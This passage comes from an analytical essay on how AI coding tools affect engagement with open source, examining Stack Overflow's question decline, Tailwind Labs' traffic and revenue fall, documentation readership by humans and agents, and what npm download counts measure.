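Users most often attribute the decline to strict moderation. In 2014 Stack Overflow made its moderation more efficient, so questions were closed faster and more often. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a Stack Overflow vice-president, wrote that too many people experienced the site as "a hostile or elitist place". Experienced users had trouble too. One of them, hopeseekr, who ranks among the top 1 percent of contributors, stopped taking part after the one question they asked in 2024 was closed almost immediately.

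The moderation changes could explain a slow decline, but they don't explain the sharp one well. The yearly total stayed above two million until 2017, three years after the changes, and above 1.3 million until 2022. Moderation probably did make the later collapse worse, since people who disliked asking on Stack Overflow had a reason to leave once a chatbot could answer them. If so, the effects of moderation and chatbots can't be neatly separated.

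The archive may also have filled up. Stack Overflow discourages duplicates, and Atwood points out that finding a new question becomes harder as the collection grows. This is also consistent with a gradual decline in subjects that change slowly. It can't explain the decline after 2022, because at the end of that year the archive already held about 95 percent of its current 24 million questions and was still attracting close to 100,000 new ones a month. Karwin adds that if repetition were the main cause, the share of questions closed as duplicates should have risen sharply, but it rose only modestly.

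People may be asking their questions elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer guesses that developers will in future gather in Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram groups. jpluimers thinks much of the activity has moved to GitHub Discussions, which are forums attached to individual projects, and Techzine suggests Reddit. None of them gives data on how many people moved.

In the best evidence on Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki found that posting in its advice forums held steady after ChatGPT's release. This shows that public questions didn't disappear everywhere, contrary to the heading of the Financial Times chart, "Humans don't ask humans coding questions any more". But steady posting doesn't suggest that a large share of Stack Overflow's users moved there. A gradual move to other venues could have contributed to the slow decline. Migration could explain the sharp fall only if hundreds of thousands of questions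 a year had appeared elsewhere, and nobody has found them.

Where developers did move their questions from Stack Overflow to a project's own Discord server or GitHub Discussions, the effect on open source could even be positive. Maintainers are more likely to see questions there, so developers' direct contact with them could have risen while the Stack Overflow count fell.

AI in search engines is another possible cause. Stack Overflow complains that AI summaries and chatbots use its answers without sending readers to the site as search results used to. PPC Land reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries, when they appeared, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8 percent. Fewer readers probably means fewer people asking questions. The loss of readers could have been quick enough to contribute to the sharp fall, and it affects developers who have never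 used a coding agent.

Of these explanations, the combined effect of AI chatbots, coding tools and search best fits the steep decline. The older problems explain why the site was already shrinking and probably why so many people were ready to leave.

### What is left of public questions

Stack Overflow now gets 969 questions a month, or about 32 a day, for all of programming. It once got thousands a day. Most packages must now go weeks or months without a new question, so the site gives maintainers almost no new publicity or hints about what confuses users. The January paper's claim that public questions have declined, if anything, understates the drop on Stack Overflow.

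Most of that loss came before the coding agents used for vibe coding. By December 2024, two months before those agents arrived, the monthly count of questions had already fallen 84 percent from its November 2022 level, to about 17,900. It has since dropped another 95 percent, a steeper decline in proportion but a much smaller one in number of questions. Coding agents may have contributed to this second drop, along with better chatbots and the site's own self-reinforcing decline, but the series can't separate their effects. It will be even less useful from now on, because so few questions remain that a further loss of engagement would barely change the count.

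## Tailwind CSS: documentation traffic and revenue

According to Adam Wathan, documentation visits at Tailwind Labs, the company behind Tailwind CSS, fell by about 40 percent and revenue fell by close to 80 percent. The drop in visits can't fully explain the drop in revenue unless the company mainly lost the visitors who were most likely to buy. Wathan later named several causes besides AI.

### What the company sold

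CSS is the language that sets the colours, spacing and layout of web pages. Developers who write it by hand usually put the styling rules in a separate file. Tailwind instead supplies many small ready-made styles, called utility classes, that developers put directly in the page's HTML. For example, `text-center` centres text and `p-4` adds a fixed amount of padding. Few people remember all the class names, so even experienced users have reason to look them up. Wathan recalls finishing the first release on Halloween 2017. By 2025 Tailwind was the most popular package of its kind, used by 51 percent of respondents to a survey of CSS developers, according to Scott (2026), in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*.

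Tailwind Labs' main paid product was Tailwind Plus (formerly Tailwind UI), a collection of ready-designed page components and website templates. It cost $299 for one person or $979 for a team of up to 25 (Gooding, 2026, *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*). Customers paid once and got everything the company added later. The company also had some income from sponsors.

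Tailwind relied on its documentation to bring in customers. The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business* describes how developers searched Google for a class name, landed on Tailwind's site, noticed the paid components and sometimes bought them. An AI tool can answer such small factual questions inside the code editor, without a visit to the site.

### The llms.txt request

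On 18 November 2025, a contributor opened a pull request to add an llms.txt file to Tailwind's documentation site. Llms.txt is a proposed web standard for giving AI models a site's content as plain text, without menus or layout. Webflow, a website-building company that has adopted it, says the format makes AI tools faster and cheaper to run. Tailwind's version would have combined all the documentation pages into one text, according to the contributor's description, which Walker reproduces. The text did not mention the paid products, so a developer whose coding agent read it would not have learned about them.

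Wathan left the request open for seven weeks. PPC Land reports that he laid off three of the company's four engineers on 6 January 2026. He then declined the request, saying he had to work out "how to make enough money for the business to be sustainable" (quoted in Neowin's *Tailwind lays off 75% employees as AI kills majority of its revenue*). After commenters pressed him, he disclosed the layoffs on 7 January.

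Willison (2026) reproduces most of that statement. Wathan wrote that 75 percent of the engineering team had lost their jobs "because of the brutal impact AI has had on our business". Documentation traffic was "down about 40% from early 2023 despite Tailwind being more popular than ever", and revenue was "down close to 80%". He called the documentation "the only way people find out about our commercial products". The layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee.

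Wathan expected an llms.txt file to reduce traffic further, but he had not tested this. Gooding points out that AI models could already read the documentation by crawling the site, which would make the file largely symbolic. In a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Tailwind CSS Lets Go 75% Of Engineers After 40% Traffic Drop*, Wathan wrote that he wanted to offer documentation suited to AI models if he could do so without making the company's position worse.

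Projects with nothing to sell on their documentation pages can have the opposite incentive. A post on the Ruby on Rails forum, *Improving LLM discoverability by introducing llms.txt, sitemap, MD routes, content negotiation*, proposes an llms.txt file for Rails, a framework for building websites in the Ruby language. It cites a benchmark in which 13 AI models produced 1,267 solutions, none of them in Ruby. Rails supporters want models to read the documentation so that they will recommend Rails. Tailwind did not have this problem because AI tools were already using it in much of the code they wrote.

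### When the fall in revenue began

The January statement dates the fall in traffic from early 2023 but gives no starting point for the fall in revenue. Some readers assumed that revenue fell over a single year. For example, 張 (2026) writes in *【Shopify併購】AI掏空開源霸主 賣家官網怎選？* that revenue fell nearly 80 percent from the year before.

In later interviews, Wathan dated the start of the revenue decline to early 2023 as well. In March 2026 he said that revenue had peaked "at the beginning of 2023" (Startups for the Rest of Us, *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*). In another interview after the layoffs, he described a steady decline since early 2023 (Tighten, *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*).

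His other figures also rule out the one-year reading. He told Startups for the Rest of Us that monthly revenue had been dropping by about $15,000 each month, which adds up to a $180,000 drop over one year. If that were 80 percent of the original monthly revenue, the company would have been left with $45,000 a month, slightly less than the monthly pay of two engineers at the $275,000 salary Wathan once advertised in *We're hiring a Design Engineer + Staff Engineer*. Yet he said revenue still covered the company's expenses, including a team of eight, and would for about another six months.

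At the same rate, monthly revenue would have fallen by $540,000 over the three years from the start of 2023. If that was an 80 percent fall, revenue would have dropped from a peak of about $675,000 a month to about $135,000. These are rough inferences from a figure Wathan gave in conversation, since the company has not published its accounts.

The three-year reading doesn't fit perfectly either. Another six months of decline would have cut monthly revenue from $135,000 to $45,000, so the company should have run short of money sooner than Wathan forecast. Revenue may have fallen faster in the early years, which would mean a higher peak and more left at the end, or the total fall may have been smaller. Rob Walling, who hosted the March interview, recalled Wathan saying that revenue was down "maybe 70%" from its peak, and Wathan didn't correct him. A 70 percent fall would leave about $231,000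 a month, which fits the six-month forecast better.

### Revenue per visit

Taking early 2023 as the starting point for both figures, each visit brought in far less money by January 2026.

| Early 2023 = 100 | If revenue fell 80% | If revenue fell 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation visits | 60 | 60 |
| Revenue | 20 | 30 |
| Revenue per visit | 33 | 50 |

Wathan's written figure, an 80 percent drop in revenue, implies that revenue per visit fell by two-thirds. The 40 percent drop in visits accounts for between a sixth and a half of the loss he reported, depending on which decline is counted first, because the two multiply. If the drop in visits is counted first, it takes revenue from 100 to 60, which is half the loss. If the drop in revenue per visit is counted first, it takes revenue from 100 to 33, and the drop in visits removes only another 13.

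This calculation treats all visits as equally valuable, which they probably weren't. Suppose that 50 of every 100 visits in early 2023 came from people new to Tailwind, and that only newcomers bought anything. If newcomers spent as much per visit as before, but their visits fell from 50 to 10 while regular users' visits stayed at 50, total visits would fall by 40 percent and revenue by 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but lost visits could explain the whole loss of revenue if most of them were newcomers' visits. Wathan has not said how many visitors were new.

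On his podcast on 7 January, Wathan said that documentation traffic was down about 40 percent from its peak, although Tailwind was roughly three times as popular as it had been at the peak. That implies a fall of about 80 percent in visits relative to use. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" describes this pattern, in which use rises while contact with the project shrinks. But Wathan didn't say how he measured popularity. If he used download counts, automated installations would exaggerate both the growth in human users and the fall in visits per user.

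### One-time purchases and new users

In the March interview, Wathan said AI was a big part of the reason for the layoffs, but not "necessarily the whole story." He said early 2023 had been such a good time for the company also because developers were still discovering Tailwind or switching to it, and because there were fewer competing products, especially free ones.

The first reason matters because the company charged customers only once, so its sales depended on the number of new users rather than the total. If a package gains 100,000 users one year and 20,000 the next, it is still growing, but sales to new users will fall by about 80 percent. By the March 2026 interview, Wathan felt that Tailwind had saturated the market and that every developer had heard of it. Revenue could have dropped a long way as new users became scarcer, even if AI had no effect.

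How much this explains depends on where Tailwind's growth since early 2023 came from. If existing users were starting more projects, or AI tools were installing Tailwind for people who never chose it, the growth brought in few new buyers. If the growth came from developers who had just discovered the package, there should have been many new buyers, and AI or free competitors become more likely explanations.

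Walling thinks an annual fee would have made the decline much slower. During the 2008 financial crisis, his own business, which relied on one-time sales, lost 90 percent of its revenue from one month to the next. Wathan doubts that an annual fee would have saved Tailwind, because individual subscribers could have downloaded all the templates and cancelled, and would have left anyway once AI could produce similar designs. But he thinks team subscriptions could have made "a pretty substantial difference".

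Free competing products probably took some sales too. Gooding mentions Nuxt UI Pro, a paid product that became free after the hosting company Vercel acquired the project behind it. Wathan gave no estimate of how many customers Tailwind lost to free products.

### AI as a replacement for the product

In the interview with Tighten, Wathan described two separate effects of AI. Developers were asking AI tools to make the components Tailwind sold, and fewer of them were discovering the paid products because they no longer read the documentation.

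Only the second of these is a loss of engagement in the January paper's sense. The first would hurt the company even if traffic hadn't changed. Someone could read Tailwind's documentation every day, see the advertisement for a $299 set of components, and still ask an AI model to make a pricing table for free. This would explain a fall in revenue per visit, which the loss of readers alone does not explain well.

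Walling, who invests in small software companies, said that those in his portfolio that sell components to developers were also suffering heavily because AI can now write that code. He mentioned only two to four companies and gave no figures, but his account is some evidence that AI was reducing demand for components generally, not just hiding Tailwind's from possible buyers.

The two effects also call for different remedies. If losing readers were the main problem, Tailwind could in principle have advertised elsewhere, perhaps through AI tools. But advertising would do little to restore sales of a product that people can now get almost free.

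### AI search and the timing of the decline

Changes in search could also have reduced traffic. Search Engine Roundtable attributes Tailwind's troubles to AI search, while The Decoder blames assistants inside code editors. Wathan's total doesn't separate the two causes. AI would be responsible in both cases, but, as with Stack Overflow, a visit lost to AI search is not evidence about vibe coding.

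Timing is a bigger problem with using Tailwind as evidence about coding agents. If revenue fell as evenly as Wathan describes, about 70 percent of the loss came in the 25 months before agents arrived in February 2025. Tools in early 2023 could answer a question about a class name, but they were much worse than later ones at designing a whole page. The early losses are therefore more consistent with a slowdown in new buyers, competition from free rivals and questions moving to chatbots than with AI-generated designs.

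AI may still have become the main cause later. A loss of $15,000 a month is a growing share of revenue as revenue shrinks. On the rough estimates above, the monthly decline rose from about 2 percent in early 2023 to about 10 percent by the end of 2025. Without the actual monthly figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the decline changed when agents appeared.

### How far to trust the founder's figures

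There is little reason to doubt that traffic and revenue both fell substantially. Wathan had access to the site's traffic data and the company's accounts, and he laid off most of his engineers because of them. He disclosed the numbers in an irritated reply to a commenter, not in a fundraising appeal.

The exact sizes of the declines are less certain. He said traffic was down "like 40% or something", and told Tighten that the pull request had been open for about six months when it had been open for seven weeks. Such slips are normal in conversation, but they are a reason not to rely much on the difference between 70 and 80 percent. His traffic count may also include AI crawlers and agents, in which case the number of human readers fell by more than 40 percent.

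Wathan's explanation of the fall is less well supported than the fall itself. He admits that he hadn't looked closely at the trend until late 2025, and he has not published an analysis separating the possible causes. Useful data would include monthly counts of new and returning visitors, the share who clicked through to the paid products, and the share of those who then bought. A steep fall in new visitors would point to AI answering beginners' questions or to a shortage of beginners. If people kept clicking through but stopped buying, free rivals or AI-generated designs would be the more likely cause.

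The company's costs mattered too. The hiring post advertised two engineering jobs when the team had six people and described the business as "independent and profitable". It refers to Tailwind 3.4 as recent and 4.0 as upcoming, so it probably dates from early 2024, when revenue had already been falling for about a year. Two salaries of $275,000 cost about $46,000 a month, roughly the amount by which monthly revenue fell every three months. The team later reached eight, and if Tailwind Labs filled both jobs at that salary, the hiring brought the cash shortage forward by about three months. Wathan could not have avoided the problem for long by hiring nobody, but the layoffs reflect the company's spending as well as the damage done by AI.

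### Sponsors, then Shopify

The company's finances recovered within weeks of the layoffs, mostly because so many people heard about them. Vercel announced a sponsorship on 8 January, according to FAUN.dev, and Gumroad, an online sales platform, also signed up. 張 lists Google AI Studio among the later sponsors. The company also had lower expenses, with three fewer engineers to pay, and by March, Wathan said, there was "enough coming in from just company sponsorships to cover our expenses", without counting product sales.

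Sponsors get publicity on Tailwind's website and more direct access to its developers when they report bugs. Wathan had disliked the idea of living on donations, but he came to see these payments as something like insurance for companies that depend on the package. This income depends on companies knowing that they use Tailwind and caring whether someone maintains it, rather than on individual developers reading the documentation and buying templates.

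He was not sure the sponsors would stay. He told Tighten that sponsorship could be the first thing a company cuts when money gets tight, and that the news coverage had given sponsors a chance to look like "the good guys". Some had ignored him when he approached them earlier. A less famous project that lost the same share of its revenue would be unlikely to attract similar support, so Tailwind's recovery is weak evidence of how most maintainers would fare.

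Wathan also found that AI made some maintenance easier. He described asking Claude Code from his phone to add routine features to Tailwind and getting a pull request about ten minutes later. Meanwhile, he was developing ui.sh, a subscription product meant to help AI tools produce better designs.

On 9 September 2026 Tailwind Labs announced that it was joining Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company that already used Tailwind heavily. Neither side disclosed the price. In the announcement, *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan (2026) said that Tailwind and his company's other open-source projects would stay free under the same licence, and that his team would continue to maintain them with Shopify's support. He did not say how many people were on the team or whether any of the engineers he had laid off had returned.

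The company closed Tailwind Plus and ui.sh to new customers at the same time. Its income from selling templates collapsed, but the package survived by moving to an employer that uses it. This resembles the way other firms already support open source by letting staff contribute during working hours. Documentation visits can no longer lead new customers to buy Tailwind Plus, so future changes in traffic will not show how much revenue a reader brings in.

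## Who reads documentation now

Few open-source projects publish their documentation traffic, so there is little to compare with Tailwind's 40 percent fall. The most useful figures come from two companies that host documentation for other organisations. Human reading appears to have fallen somewhat at one host during 2025 and risen slightly at the other during 2026, while reading by AI tools appears to have grown severalfold at both.

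### Traffic at other projects

LeadDev presents the loss of documentation readers as a general effect of AI-assisted work, but gives a documentation figure only for Tailwind. Contributors to Django, a Python web framework, discussed Wathan's statement in the forum thread *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* but couldn't say whether their own readership had fallen, because the project has no analytics directly on its website. Open Web Docs pays writers to work on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers. Its *Impact and Transparency Report 2025* covers contributions and finances but gives no page views.

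Grafana, which makes open-source monitoring software, has seen a pattern similar to Tailwind's in its community spaces. *What We're No Longer Seeing* (Averick, 2026) recounts figures that David Allen, Grafana's head of developer relations, presented at a conference. Organic traffic to those spaces (mostly visits from unpaid search results) fell by about 30 percent as people took their questions to AI models. Allen had come to expect the community to grow by 8 to 18 percent a quarter, but one quarter the number dropped 27 percent, while the total number of users kept rising. People use these spaces to ask each other for help, so the figures are closer to the Stack Overflow evidence than to documentation visits.

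The documentation host GitBook publishes the split between human and AI page views, which allows a rough estimate of how human reading changed during 2025. According to GitBook, AI tools accounted for less than 10 percent of page views at the start of the year, and AI page views in December were "over 500% or 5x more" than in January. GitBook's *AI agents are now the majority reader of your docs* (2026) puts the December share at about 41 percent. If 10 of every 100 page views in January were by AI, and AI views grew to 50 by December, human views would have fallen from 90 to about 72, or 20 percent. If "5x more" means six times as many, the fall is only 4 percent. Holidays may also have lowered the December figure, and GitBook's customers will have changed during the year.

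*The internet is being read by agents*, a page of live statistics from Mintlify, another host, shows human readership growing by a factor of 1.2 between February and August 2026. If that figure compares monthly totals, August's three extra days account for about half of the growth. New customers may account for some of the rest, since the count covers every site Mintlify hosts.

| Site | What the figure counts | Period | Change |
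|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (Wathan) | Documentation visits | Early 2023 to January 2026 | −40% |
| GitBook customers | Human page views, inferred | January to December 2025 | −4% to −20% |
| Mintlify customers | Human visits | February to August 2026 | +20% |
| Grafana (Averick) | Organic traffic to community spaces | Not stated | About −30% |

Tailwind's fall averages about 16 percent a year, so the GitBook estimate is compatible with a similar decline or with almost none. The Mintlify series starts three years after Tailwind's decline began, so it would not show readers who left in 2023. Neither host separates open-source packages from commercial products.

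A fall in visits to a documentation site also needs to be compared with traffic elsewhere on the web. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an outside estimate that Wikipedia lost 23 percent of its visits between 2022 and 2025. Coding agents are unlikely to explain that decline, and the article's author doubts that AI summaries explain it. News sites have lost search traffic too, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A project whose documentation lost a fifth of its visits over those years may have followed the general trend, though Tailwind lost a larger share than Wikipedia did.

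### How an AI tool learns about a package

When a developer asks a coding agent for a chart, the agent can draw on three main sources of information about the charting package. According to Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026), the software around the AI model first gathers the developer's request, relevant project files, any standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then reads this and determines whether it has enough information to start writing code.

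A coding agent can often use a popular package without looking up its documentation, because the model's training data included the documentation and many examples of the package in use. A crawler, which copies web pages in bulk, collected those pages months earlier. The model can then help any number of developers without anyone visiting the site again. If the package has changed since then, the agent may write code for the old version.

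The model can search the web and fetch a page during the task if it needs more information. Agents differ in how readily they do this. dbt Labs, which makes tools for preparing data, found that agents answering questions about its product sometimes fetched a page and sometimes relied on training data. An agent may also query a separate documentation service, in which case the project's own site may receive no request from the agent.

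The agent can also read files inside the installed package. npm puts each package in a folder on the developer's computer, often with an introductory text called a README, which the agent can open without using the network.

Agents seem to rarely open local reference material. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 94,813 actions from 557 real coding sessions and found that 3.2 percent involved documentation files. Most of those files were written for or by agents, such as standing instructions or the agent's own working notes. Agents consulted documentation files 1,615 times, but only about 37 of those consultations (2.3 percent) were of API references, which list a package's functions and how to call them. The study covered files in the project and its installed packages, but not websites or what the model remembered from training. It therefore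 shows only that agents seldom open local copies of API references, not that they ignore API references altogether.

### What counts as a visit

Website owners count visits in two ways. Browser-side analytics record a visit when the reader's browser runs a small script in the page. Server logs record every request for a page, whether it comes from a person, an agent or a crawler.

| Source of the agent's knowledge | Browser-side analytics | Server log |
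|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing when the agent uses it | Only the crawler's earlier request |
| Page fetched during the task | Usually nothing | One or more requests |
| Files in the installed package | Nothing | Nothing |

Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, set up a documentation site and had nine coding agents and six AI assistants retrieve it, three times each, to record how their visits appear in a site's traffic. Every tool made between one and four requests per prompt, and none requested the site's llms.txt file. Only two of the nine coding agents, Aider and OpenCode, used a full browser that runs a page's scripts, so typical browser-side analytics would miss the other seven. A developer who used to read a page and now has Claude Code fetch it is therefore no longer counted, although the page is still in use.

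Server logs include these agents, and site owners usually distinguish them from people by checking the name each program sends with its request, along with known network addresses. In Borysenko's tests, OpenCode sent the same kind of name as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a filter based on names would treat it as a person. Claude Code and several others sent the names of general-purpose software for fetching web pages, so a site owner could tell that a program made the request but not which agent it was.

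Bot traffic can hide a fall in human readers. Wikipedia's operator found an 8 percent annual fall in human page views, and Lacsina reports in *From clicks to chat* that the fall became visible only after the operator tightened its rules for identifying bots. A documentation site whose server logs show steady traffic could also be losing human readers.

### How much of the traffic is AI

Companies that sell documentation hosting have published the largest counts of AI readers. They also sell features for serving AI tools, so they benefit if customers think this audience is large. Their figures disagree in ways that matter for "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source".

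| Count | AI agents | People or browsers | Main agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBook, one week in April and May 2026 | 38.9% | 36.2% | ChatGPT 54% of agent traffic, coding agents under 7% |
| Mintlify's co-founder, Wang, 30 days | 45.3% | 45.8% | Claude Code and Cursor over 95% of agent traffic |

The rest of the traffic in each row came from crawlers and other programs. GitBook excludes this traffic in its headline claim that agents are now the majority. Excluding it raises the agents' share to 51.8 percent.

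GitBook counted fewer than 1.7 million page views by coding agents in a week when people made 22 million. ChatGPT made far more than coding agents did, but GitBook thinks many of its requests came from customers asking about a product rather than from developers writing code. According to Wang's figures, coding agents read almost as much as people do. The two companies have different customers, which may explain part of the difference. GitBook also couldn't identify the source of 22 percent of its agent traffic, some of which could have come from coding agents. Wang's count is also incomplete, because OpenAI's Codex does not identify itself.

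Mintlify's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. *The state of docs traffic* (Yang, 2026) reports 213 million agent requests and 105 million human page loads for most of July. Agents made up about two-thirds of that traffic, up from 15 percent at the start of the year. Wang had earlier counted 358 million agent requests in 30 days. If agent traffic rose steeply all year, the earlier count should be lower, unless the two counts define a request differently. Yang counts people through browser-side page loads, while Wang sorted every request by the name its sender gave.

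An agent's request is also not equivalent to a person reading a page. In a Mintlify test across 20 documentation sites, coding agents working from ordinary web pages requested an average of 2.23 dead addresses per retrieval because they guessed where pages were. Yang points out that better agents would make fewer requests for the same work. The agent share can also rise without any extra use if a tool previously counted as a browser starts requesting plain-text pages, which identifies it as a machine.

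Some of this traffic probably has no developer waiting for it. Mintlify's human readership drops by 34 percent at weekends, but its agent readership by only 9 percent. Requests that Claude makes on a user's behalf fall by almost 60 percent, as expected if they follow the working week. Much of the remainder may come from scheduled jobs or from crawlers collecting training data, which Mintlify appears to count as agents.

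### What a missing visit can mean

Suppose visits to a package's documentation fall from 100 a day to 60. Some of the missing visitors may be developers who know the package well enough to direct an AI tool and no longer look things up. Others may still get the documentation's content, but through an AI tool. Still others may have the package in their project without ever having heard of it.

Browser-side analytics would show the same 40 percent fall in each case, but the effects on the maintainer differ. Developers who read less can still recommend the package, report bugs or sponsor it. Those who get its documentation through an AI tool can too, as long as the tool names the package, but they no longer see anything advertised on the site. People who don't know they use the package can't do any of this unless they learn about it from an error message or their agent. The January paper's argument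 is strongest for this group.

The Django thread shows why the distinction matters for funding. One contributor feared that a fall in readers would weaken the pitch to sponsors, whose logos appear on the documentation pages. Another found that only three of the seven largest sponsors used links that could identify Django as the source of a visit. The other four may sponsor Django because they depend on it or want to attract programmers, and so may care less about traffic. A third contributor suggested printing sponsors' names when a developer starts a new project from the command line, but a developer who has an agent run the command wouldn't see them.

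### Watching developers work

Traffic figures can't separate these cases, but researchers can watch what developers do. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

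The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was statistically significant, at 4.15 points out of 27. That is about 15 percent, not the 17 percent the paper gives. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught those participants how Trio works.

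The trial measured learning rather than use of documentation. Shen and Tamkin noted each web search in the screen recordings, but their paper doesn't compare the number of searches between the groups or report visits to Trio's documentation. They have published the annotated transcripts, so someone could still compare the searches. But the instructions explained the parts of Trio that participants needed, so they had less reason to visit its website than they would have had at work.

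The best evidence on reading comes from participants' comments and their questions to the assistant. One member of the AI group admitted to getting lazy and not reading the introduction to Trio "as closely as I would have otherwise". More participants got the same information through AI. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available, 21 asked the assistant to explain something. One asked whether Trio's sleep function accepts fractions of a second, which a package's documentation would normally answer.

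Participants who asked the AI assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. Those who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent. These groups had only seven and four people, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more capable ones may have preferred to ask questions. Still, the gap suggests that a developer can learn a package through an AI tool without reading much of its documentation directly.

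The instructions told every participant that the package was Trio, so the trial can't show how often people use a package without knowing it. Shen and Tamkin didn't test a coding agent, but they expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less of the user.

Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, recorded the web searches and AI prompts of ten advanced students as they extended a large, unfamiliar program, five of them with AI. Those five repeatedly handed parts of the work to AI, but all 25 problem-solving behaviours Anderson identified appeared in both groups. The study is too small to estimate reliably how much AI reduces any of these behaviours, but it is some evidence that developers with AI still investigate problems themselves.

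### Where developers say they look for help

In surveys, developers report a larger drop in searching than in reading. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers who use AI to rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI | Rated lower, same or higher with AI |
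|---|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 | 34, 11, 3 |
| I read documentation to solve a problem | 4.25 | 3.31 | 25, 13, 10 |
| I talk through technical problems with peers | 4.00 | 3.06 | 26, 19, 3 |

Searching had the largest drop of all 26 statements. Reading documentation fell about half as much and stayed above the neutral score of 3. Ten people said they read more of it with AI. This pattern would make sense if AI tools often find the right page or answer but developers still read some documentation to check what the tools find.

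These ratings measure agreement, not hours or page views, so a drop from 4.25 to 3.31 doesn't mean reading fell by 22 percent. The statement about searching combines documentation with forums such as Stack Overflow, and a respondent who reads documentation inside a chat window might well agree with the statement about reading. The respondents came from one American university and from online programming communities, and they had to remember or imagine how they work without AI. People with less than five years' experience reported a much smaller average difference across the 26 statements. Most of this less experienced group had spent two years or less programming without AI, so they had little basis for comparison.

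AI tools can also introduce developers to packages. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), a large majority of survey respondents (119) said they used AI to learn about new technologies. Some interviewees said it helped them get acquainted with several technologies without researching each one. A maintainer could therefore gain users while losing documentation visits. But many respondents found new technologies harder to understand through AI, which would give them a reason to go back to the documentation.

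None of these surveys or experiments measured whether people could name the packages in a finished project. Researchers could test this by having developers build the same application by hand, with a chat assistant and with a coding agent, then asking them which packages it uses and where they would report a bug.

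## Package downloads and what they say about human users

In the chart by Koren and colleagues, Tailwind's weekly npm downloads rise while Stack Overflow questions tagged tailwind-css fall. Each line is scaled so that its March 2025 average equals 100. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a doubling takes up the same height anywhere on the chart. The invented numbers below show how such an index works.

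| Invented figures | Downloads a week | Downloads index | Questions a week | Questions index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 5 million | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| March 2025 | 10 million | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| January 2026 | 20 million | 200 | 10 | 20 |

Downloads doubled twice, while questions fell by 75 percent and then by 80 percent. The first fall removed 150 questions a week and the second only 40, but the index columns don't show these counts. A package that went from 2,000 questions to 500 and then 100 would have the same line. The download and question lines meet in March 2025 only because the index sets both to 100 there.

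Small counts also make a line jumpy. In the last row, five more questions would raise the index from 20 to 30, as much as 10 million more downloads would. The real tag may well have had counts this small. Stack Overflow averaged about 9,100 questions a month in 2025, so a tag on 1 percent of them would have appeared about 20 times a week.

### Did Tailwind lose more questions than other subjects?

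The number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell 84 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, so a tag that kept the same share of all questions would also have fallen 84 percent, whatever its package's users were doing.

The simplest way to separate Tailwind's decline from the site's is to divide the tag's questions by all questions on the site in the same month. If that share stayed steady, Tailwind lost questions only as fast as the rest of the site. If it halved, something about Tailwind or its users made the loss worse. But Wathan said Tailwind was about three times as popular in January 2026 as when its documentation traffic peaked. If that means three times as many people used it, the share should have risen, and even a steady share would mean that questions per user fell faster than elsewhere.

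A second test would compare Tailwind with packages of similar age and audience that AI tools seldom use. If coding agents lead developers to ask fewer questions, the number of questions tagged with the packages agents use most should fall further. Chatbots could produce the same pattern, since they also do best on popular packages. The comparison would therefore have to look for an additional fall after agents arrived in February 2025, when developers were already asking few questions.

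The January paper reports neither test. The first would be easy to run, since the public Stack Exchange Data Explorer can count questions by tag. Until someone publishes the result, the decline shows only that Tailwind's users asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, not that they withdrew more than other developers did.

*AI Has Taken Over Open Source* (Staltz, 2026) reports a similar divergence between Google searches and package downloads for date pickers, the small calendars that let people choose a date on a web page. Searches for terms such as "React date picker" were fairly steady until 2024 and then fell by about 80 percent by 2026. Downloads of the package react-datepicker kept growing over the same period, and grew faster from mid-2025.

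Google's index measures a search term's share of all searches, so a general fall in searching can't explain the drop, but programmers switching from Google to AI tools could. The timing also suggests two separate changes, since searches started falling before coding agents arrived and downloads grew faster afterward. Staltz concludes that AI is "now primarily in control of software supply chains", which is a broad claim to base on one kind of component. Staltz works for Socket, which sells tools for checking packages that nobody has reviewed by hand.

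### What an npm download counts

npm counts a download each time its registry successfully delivers a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014) calls this count "naïve by design". It includes downloads by build servers, which automatically assemble and test a program whenever someone changes the code. It also includes downloads by mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, and by robots that fetch every package for analysis. Dozens of mirrors copy each new version of a package, so a maintainer can raise the count slightly just by publishing more often.

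The count misses some real use because a computer that has installed a package before usually takes it from a local store, called a cache, and npm records no download. But many teams run each test on a fresh virtual computer with an empty cache, which downloads every package again.

One install command can also produce many downloads. Most packages need other packages to work, and npm fetches those too. A developer who installs one package by name may add to the download counts of dozens of others she has never heard of.

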